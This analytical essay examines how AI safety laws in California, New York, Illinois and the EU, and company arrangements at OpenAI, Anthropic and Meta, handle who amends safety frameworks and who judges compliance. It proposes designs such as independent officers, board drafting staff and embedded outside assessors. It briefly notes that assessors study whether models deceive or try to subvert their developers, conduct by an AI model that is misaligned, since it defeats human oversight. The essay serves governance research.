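New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final wording, set by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. Developers must cover the same ten subjects "in detail" in their frameworks, comply with those frameworks, and publish material changes with a justification within 30 days. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each, and again only the attorney general can sue.

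RAISE also creates an office that can write regulations, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. The office may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks, but the act does not expressly empower it to reject amendments to them.

A later bill with the same title, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dated May 15, would require the office to set minimum standards by July 2028 and review them every year. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Larkfield could then shorten its list of protections only as far as the state's minimum. This would limit what executives can change, but it would not divide powers inside the company.

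Illinois deals more directly with compliance judgements. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them.

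The act requires a company to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to interpret that framework. At Larkfield, the auditor could conclude that a funded plan is not a finished protection. The auditor also sees unredacted documents, as Wilson Sonsini explains, and could compare the date of an amendment with the company's internal findings about the model it was about to release. Outsiders lacked this information about Anthropic's footnote.

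The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, would require the auditor to report whether the developer had "substantially complied", describe material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Under the May text, the auditor would also assess how the developer had designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance. No other state law comes this close to addressing combined roles. An auditor could write that Larkfield's controls are weak because its chief executive judges whether her own product must be delayed. The company would have to publish the criticism but would not have to change the arrangement.

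It is not the auditor's job to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether an amendment was wise. If Larkfield cut its list to fourteen protections in January, an auditor arriving in June would find all fourteen in place and a justification published on time, and would have to report that the company had complied.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, who objected even to this limited role, warning that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations". Deciding what "meet" covers does require subjective judgement, but executives already make the same judgements and have a larger stake in the answer.

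A more serious weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The May text barred either side from having a financial interest in the other and barred fees that depended on the result, but the auditor may still want to be hired again the next year.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show that they meet those duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that it would affect only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

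The code divides responsibility for the largest risks into four parts and describes who should hold each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or products |
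| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the risk work, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the risk work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

Under the code, one executive could not both own risks and monitor them, because risk owners run the core business and the monitoring executive must not. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan was both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer at Anthropic. Someone with both jobs could own the risks but could not be the monitoring executive. The code does not expressly stop the monitoring executive from also providing assurance, although she would then be advising the board on the quality of her own work.

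*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving the assurance role to internal auditors, because they can have unrestricted access to company information and check more continuously than most outsiders. Larkfield has no such auditors.

The arrangement in the table is a safe harbour, so a company that follows it is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. A company that combines the roles can still argue that its arrangement suits its structure, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, would have to decide whether it agreed. The code requires small companies to have a monitoring executive but lets that person also run research or products.

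The code doesn't explicitly include the decision to accept a model's remaining risk in any of the four responsibilities. That decision probably belongs with the owners, so a head of research could make it based on someone else's assessment. The code therefore keeps the person who assesses the risk apart from the people who want the release, but it doesn't clearly do the same for whoever makes the final decision. The company must explain to the AI Office how it decided to go ahead, normally by the time it puts the model on the market.

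#### Changing a framework under the code

A framework must describe how the company will update it and determine that an update is "confirmed". The glossary defines "confirmed" as having "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company writes those procedures, so it can give the approval power to its board, its chief executive or the same executive who monitors compliance.

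For every update, the company must log what changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. At least every 12 months, it must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, listing any lapses and the reasons for them. It must do this sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework's adequacy or the company's compliance with it has seriously declined. The AI Office can ask for records of the company's key decisions, which could show whether the company met its old rule when it adopted a looser one.

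The code also limits what an amendment may contain, because an update has to keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". A much shorter list of protections against theft might fail that test even if Larkfield's board approved it. California and Illinois have no comparable minimum standard, and New York's would depend on the May bill. The effect of the European standard will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets "state-of-the-art".

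The code requires a company to confirm its first framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but it sets no waiting period for updates. Larkfield could still amend its framework on Monday and release a model on Tuesday, and the AI Office would have the new text by the following Monday.

### OpenAI's answer to these laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is both the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European code. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it.

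The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, the general counsel, and the heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security and compliance may propose updates to the new document. This is better than Larkfield's arrangement because a security chief who wants a stricter rule can propose one without the chief executive's help.

It is much less clear who accepts or refuses a proposal. OpenAI titled the relevant passage "Update and approval process" but named no approver in it. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed to keep the document adequate. Material updates go "for oversight" to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU. That wording does not give the directors a vote, and OpenAI does not say whether they see an update before it takes effect.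 Executive leadership presumably approves updates, as it does for the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for release decisions, so the chief executive or a delegate still makes them. Legal and compliance staff check that the company's risk work follows the new document, the FGF. If a yearly assessment under the European code finds that the work doesn't follow it, OpenAI will carry out a remediation plan "and update the FGF as appropriate". Sometimes the rule is at fault, but this lets OpenAI respond to a breach by changing the rule, as Anthropic did for three of its four shortfalls in 2024.

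Having two documents also affects which promises the law enforces. The new document's top cyber tier closely resembles the Critical threshold, but only the Preparedness Framework includes the instruction to halt further development. The new document commits OpenAI not to deploy a model while its remaining risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI had kept developing Astra without a pause, it might have broken the Preparedness Framework and still complied with its official framework under California law. The safeguard at issue in February also appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

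An attorney general could reply that OpenAI itself described the two documents as "together" setting out its practices, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. A law that penalises companies for breaking their official frameworks also gives them a reason to keep their strictest promises outside those frameworks.

### Which law touches which power

None of the four sets of rules requires a company to give the power to amend its policy and the power to judge compliance to different people, though all four affect both powers. When a company amends its policy, the American laws mostly require it to disclose the change. Illinois adds an outside check, but only on compliance. The European code goes furthest on both amendment and compliance.

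| Rules | Amendment | Compliance judgement | Separation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Company judges, attorney general can sue | None |
| New York, RAISE (January 2027) | Same, and a state office can add reporting rules | Same | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Same as California | Outside auditor checks every year, attorney general can sue | Auditor from developer |
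| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Log the reasons, notify the AI Office within five business days, stay state-of-the-art | Monitoring executive assesses risk, AI Office can ask for records | Monitoring from research and products, unless the company justifies another arrangement |

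## How could an AI company divide the powers, and what would each division cost?

No law yet requires an AI developer to separate these powers, so Larkfield would have to do it voluntarily. It could have an officer with no say over the rules judge compliance, or give its directors the means to write rules themselves. It could also delay when looser rules take effect, send disputes to an outsider, or let independent researchers work in its offices and publish what they find. A company could adopt several of these at once.

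### A compliance officer who cannot propose changes

Under this design, the chief executive hands the judgement of compliance to an officer who reports to a board committee. The officer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether Larkfield meets its Security Standard, but she has no part in changing the thresholds or the standard. She also needs the power to interpret the framework. Otherwise the chief executive could tell her that a funded plan counts as a finished protection, and she would have to report that Larkfield had all twenty protections.

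The officer would leave a dated record. Suppose she tells the committee on March 3 that Larkfield has finished fourteen protections, and on March 10 the chief executive proposes a standard that requires exactly those fourteen. The directors would vote knowing which model the change would release. Outsiders still don't have this information about Anthropic's insider footnote.

But the executives could still amend the rule. In the earlier example, amending cost them 20 and waiting cost them 100, and a stricter judge changes neither number. If Larkfield published the officer's finding, the executives would choose to wait only if the criticism added more than 80 to the cost of amending.

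The officer would probably not slow the company down much. A week's wait would cost the company about 4% as much as a six-month wait, and she could shorten her review by working alongside the testers instead of after them. A more serious objection is that few people are qualified to judge whether a model "can" break into a well-defended network, and many of them already work for AI developers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case where outsiders reviewed a safety test they did not run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained a copy to be dangerous, to estimate the worst that an attacker could do. Few organisations outside the largest developers can run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, and their comments led it to change the final procedure. Reviewing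 the experiment took far fewer resources than running it. Larkfield's officer would have an advantage over those assessors, since she could ask the company's engineers to run a test again.

But she would depend on those engineers for her evidence, and they may tell her less once she can delay their release. American pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration because it can penalise them, so since 1976 they have sent confidential reports to NASA, which has no such power. Larkfield's engineers might also need someone other than the officer to report to in confidence.

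The company would also lose the amendments she might have suggested. Someone who applies a rule every week is often the first to notice that it is pointless, which is presumably why the Basel Committee wants compliance staff to propose changes. Larkfield could recover most of that knowledge by having her send the board a list of rules that are unclear or don't work, while others draft the amendments.

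The design fails if the officer loses her independence. If the chief executive controls her pay and budget, she may report breaches without insisting on action, as JPMorgan's risk officers did. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher at GovAI, suggested that AI companies adopt the banks' three lines model, in which internal auditors would check the officer's work and that of the research and product teams.

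In a later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argued that auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture, and hear from whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that auditors add friction, that senior managers can gain influence over them, and that the benefit depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

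Developers have since adopted parts of this. Microsoft put its framework under internal audit, Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check of its procedures, and OpenAI's legal and compliance staff check its risk work. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives still make the final compliance decision.

### A board committee with its own staff

Larkfield's directors can refuse an amendment, but only the chief executive can write one. The board could give a committee or a separate trust the right to draft amendments, and a few employees to help. In the agenda-setter example, directors who could write proposals would get their preferred strictness of 7, while a chief executive with the sole right to write them could hold the directors to 4. Directors who could write proposals could also tighten a weak rule that the chief executive would rather leave alone.

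Directors need staff to make good use of the right to draft, because if they don't know which of the six protections matter, they will mostly defer to the person who does. A recent assessment gives some idea of how many people this takes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work. A committee that wanted answers to six questions of that size each year would need three or four people. Larkfield could easily pay them, but it might struggle to find people who understand security well enough to argue with its head of security.

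No large developer's published rules give directors drafting staff, so there is little evidence of how this would work in practice. The closest arrangements give directors better information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review of a Risk Report, but it only advises on amendments. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. The directors will then have a source that OpenAI's executives cannot edit. Banks are a discouraging precedent, since Stulz and his colleagues found that legally required risk committees did not reduce risk on average.

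Managers may also become less open with a better-informed board, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Larkfield's head of security might stop mentioning doubts about a protection if the committee's staff turned each doubt into a draft amendment.

The same problem could also arise on the board. If the compliance officer reports to the committee that drafts the amendments, the same few directors write the rules and supervise their application. Larkfield could avoid this by having her report to a different committee and having the full board vote on amendments. This would not remove any financial interest that directors have through owning shares.

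### Looser rules that skip the current model

This design would not reassign any powers. The board would still approve amendments, but an amendment that loosened the framework would not apply to the model whose assessment prompted it. If Larkfield shortened its list of twenty protections this month, the model now awaiting release would still need all of them, so the company could not release it sooner by amending the rule.

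Executives could argue about what "prompted" an amendment, so a cutoff date would work better. Larkfield could apply a looser rule only to models it starts training after it publishes the change, and apply a tighter rule at once. Some amendments loosen some rules and tighten others, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. Instead of classifying such a change, Larkfield could require the waiting model to satisfy both the old text and the new one.

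The executives could still get around this. Suppose Larkfield can train and release a new model in four months. The executives could amend the rule today, abandon the waiting model and release its successor two months before the older model would have met the standard. On the earlier scale, they would lose about 67 from the four-month delay and 20 from the amendment. The total of 87 is less than the 100 they would lose by complying, so they would amend the rule. They would comply only if a new model took longer than about 4.8 months. Making every looser rule take effect after a fixed six months would prevent this, but later models would sometimes have to wait too.

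Drafters can also write the loosening into a policy in advance. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays changes to legislators' pay until after an election, but a 1989 law gives members of Congress automatic yearly adjustments. In *Boehner v. Anderson* (1994), a federal appeals court ruled that the adjustments did not each need a separate election. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals similarly lets the company lower its safeguards for a current model without amending its policy.

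The main objection to this design is that early rules are often wrong, and each mistake would apply to one more model. In the earlier example of ten proposed amendments, three of them sound, holding the waiting model to the old rule every time costs a total of 1,000 in delay. If the old rules prevented no harm in the three sound cases, they would have to prevent an average of about 143 in each of the other seven to justify that delay. Protections against the theft of a model that can attack networks may prevent that much harm, but a rule about how often to run tests probably would not. A company might therefore reasonably limit the delay to amendments that weaken safeguards.

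Many emergencies would pose little problem because they call for tighter rules, which would take effect immediately. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a response of this sort. An emergency that needs a looser rule is harder to handle. For example, hospitals might need to use Larkfield's unreleased model to find a flaw that attackers are exploiting. The board could grant a waiver that covers only those hospitals and expires after thirty days, and publish it within the four business days that the SEC allows. Executives should not grant the waiver themselves, because they may be tempted to call a competitor's launch an emergency.

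### The test interval and Astra under these three designs

The table shows what each design would probably have changed when Anthropic doubled its test interval in 2024 and when OpenAI had to work out a Critical standard for Astra in 2026.

| Design | Anthropic's test interval, 2024 | OpenAI's Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer without proposal power | Same finding of a breach, and somebody else would have had to suggest the six-month interval | Same finding in August, but whoever wrote the standard would not have judged whether Astra met it |
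| Board committee with drafting staff | The committee could have proposed a hundred-day limit or asked for evidence that rushed tests are worse | The committee could have written a Critical standard before August |
| Looser rules skip the current model | Existing models would have stayed on the three-month schedule | Unclear, because the new standard both added duties and ended a halt |

None of the designs would have mattered much to Anthropic in 2024, because the old interval was not delaying a release. The committee would have helped the most, because the dispute was over a factual question that its staff could have investigated. Postponing the change would have required about two extra rounds of tests per model each year. If Anthropic is right that the shorter interval leads to worse tests, postponement would also have made its assessments slightly worse.

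An independent officer would have changed what happened with Astra in September. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate without a pass mark, and she would have needed one to judge the safeguards. If she had insisted on having it first, the executives could not have chosen it after seeing the score. But she could not have written the standard herself, so Astra would have been halted until someone else did.

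A drafting committee could have written the standard much earlier. Directors with their own staff might have noticed during the sixteen months before the Astra finding that the standard was still missing, but they might also have set one that did not fit the model when it arrived.

Postponing looser rules until later models would have worked badly for Astra. OpenAI's framework required a halt until the company had specified safeguards, so specifying them removed a restriction on Astra. If that counted as loosening, OpenAI could not have released Astra under the new standard, although it could have released a nearly identical model that it started training a week later. Requiring Astra to satisfy both the old and new texts avoids this problem, because the old text required only that a standard exist and that the model meet it. But that requirement would have changed nothing, and the executives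 would still have written the standard after seeing the model.

### An outside adjudicator

Larkfield could let somebody outside the company decide what its framework means. Meta does this with its rules on what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta writes the rules, and since 2020 the Oversight Board, a panel that includes academics, former politicians and journalists, has reviewed selected user appeals. The newspaper Dawn explains that the board's rulings on those cases bind Meta, but its recommendations on the rules do not. Meta only has to answer the recommendations publicly within 60 days, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*.

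A 2023 case involved both powers. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta had left up as newsworthy. The board ruled that Meta had to remove the video and recommended that it suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

Meta appears to have carried out every binding ruling, which outsiders can check fairly easily because each ruling concerns particular posts. Its record on recommendations is more mixed. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) found "implementation or progress" on 74% of more than 300 recommendations, using the board's own method, which requires Meta to supply proof. Social Media Today, citing the board's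 five-year report, described 75% as implemented. If that figure also counts partial progress, as the 74% does, Meta has fully carried out a smaller share.

Under this arrangement, a panel at Larkfield could decide that a funded plan is not a finished protection, and the company would have to accept the decision. The chief executive could no longer win an argument by reinterpreting the rule, but she could still propose a shorter list of protections, and the panel could only advise against it.

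Meta used that freedom in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board criticised the company that April for announcing the changes hastily, but it could only recommend that Meta assess their effects. Meta later asked the board for advice on extending Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced fact-checking, to other countries.

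Meta's obedience to individual rulings is weak evidence that AI developers would obey them, because a ruling on one video costs Meta almost nothing. A ruling against Larkfield could cost the company six months of sales. Meta complies because that is usually its cheapest option, and nobody has tested what it would do if a single case were worth as much as a major product.

Adjudication is also slow. Meta's board normally has 90 days to decide a case and up to 30 for an urgent one. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, so even an urgent ruling could have come after the release. Larkfield would do better to ask for a ruling on what "meets" covers long before a decision about a model depended on the answer.

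The panel would need to understand security, and Larkfield would have to show it which protections were missing, information that would help a thief. A small panel of vetted specialists could reduce that risk, but the panel would still depend on the company for its money and its remit, as Meta's board largely does. Larkfield could fund the panel through a trust and sign a contract that outlasted any amendment to the framework, so that the executives could not abolish the panel as easily as they could delete a clause from their own policy.

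### Assessors inside the company

The newest arrangement gives outsiders information but no power to make decisions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI followed a month later, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

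Both companies let the assessors write their own reports and kept the right to remove confidential material.

| Assessor | What it examines | What limits its reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's own research, in its first report | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI can redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
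| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

None of them can approve or block a release, or propose, approve or veto an amendment to a framework. At OpenAI they examine particular claims about how models behave but do not decide whether the company has met its framework.

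In its first report, METR concluded from about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

These estimates matter for Anthropic's policy, which sets its threshold for AI research at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. If METR's central figures are right, AI alone has raised the rate of progress to about 1.8 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 1), slightly short of doubling. But the estimates range from far below the threshold to well above it, and the threshold may not use the same measure or starting date. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether Anthropic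 has crossed the threshold, and they can ask the board to change it.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Assessors can also get a company to change its mind. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions.

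At OpenAI the limits are tighter. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its six-week pilot is not comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work at OpenAI for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

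Access to employees matters especially when executives combine these roles, because they usually interpret a framework in meetings and emails. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

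Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Companies have a fair reason for such a rule, since one engineer's account of a meeting may be wrong. But an assessor who heard about a lenient interpretation of a safeguard might be unable to report it, and Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

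Critics doubt that any of this restrains a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR discloses the ties and shares an office building with some AI developers' employees. The point about authority matters most here, because a bank supervisor can order changes and METR cannot. Even that authority doesn't guarantee restraint, since JPMorgan's supervisor received the reports of the London traders' breaches and didn't question them.

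If newspapers report that independent experts work inside Larkfield, customers and legislators may wrongly assume that somebody would stop a bad release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The same warning applies to a compliance officer whom the chief executive can replace, or a committee that has never refused anything. Such an arrangement can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop asking questions.

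The best protection so far is the assessors' right to describe the limits of their own work. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors could not publish anything without its written approval. A year later, Apollo could complain publicly in the middle of its pilot, and Transluce has promised to list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but insisted that it falls short of Altman's promise, which is a fair summary of the published terms.

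Companies also want time to respond before a finding is made public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles that OpenAI published in September. The delay protects users when the finding is a security flaw, but if the finding is that executives misread their own framework, it would let them amend the text before the finding is published, unless the assessor recorded the date they learned of it and could publish that date.
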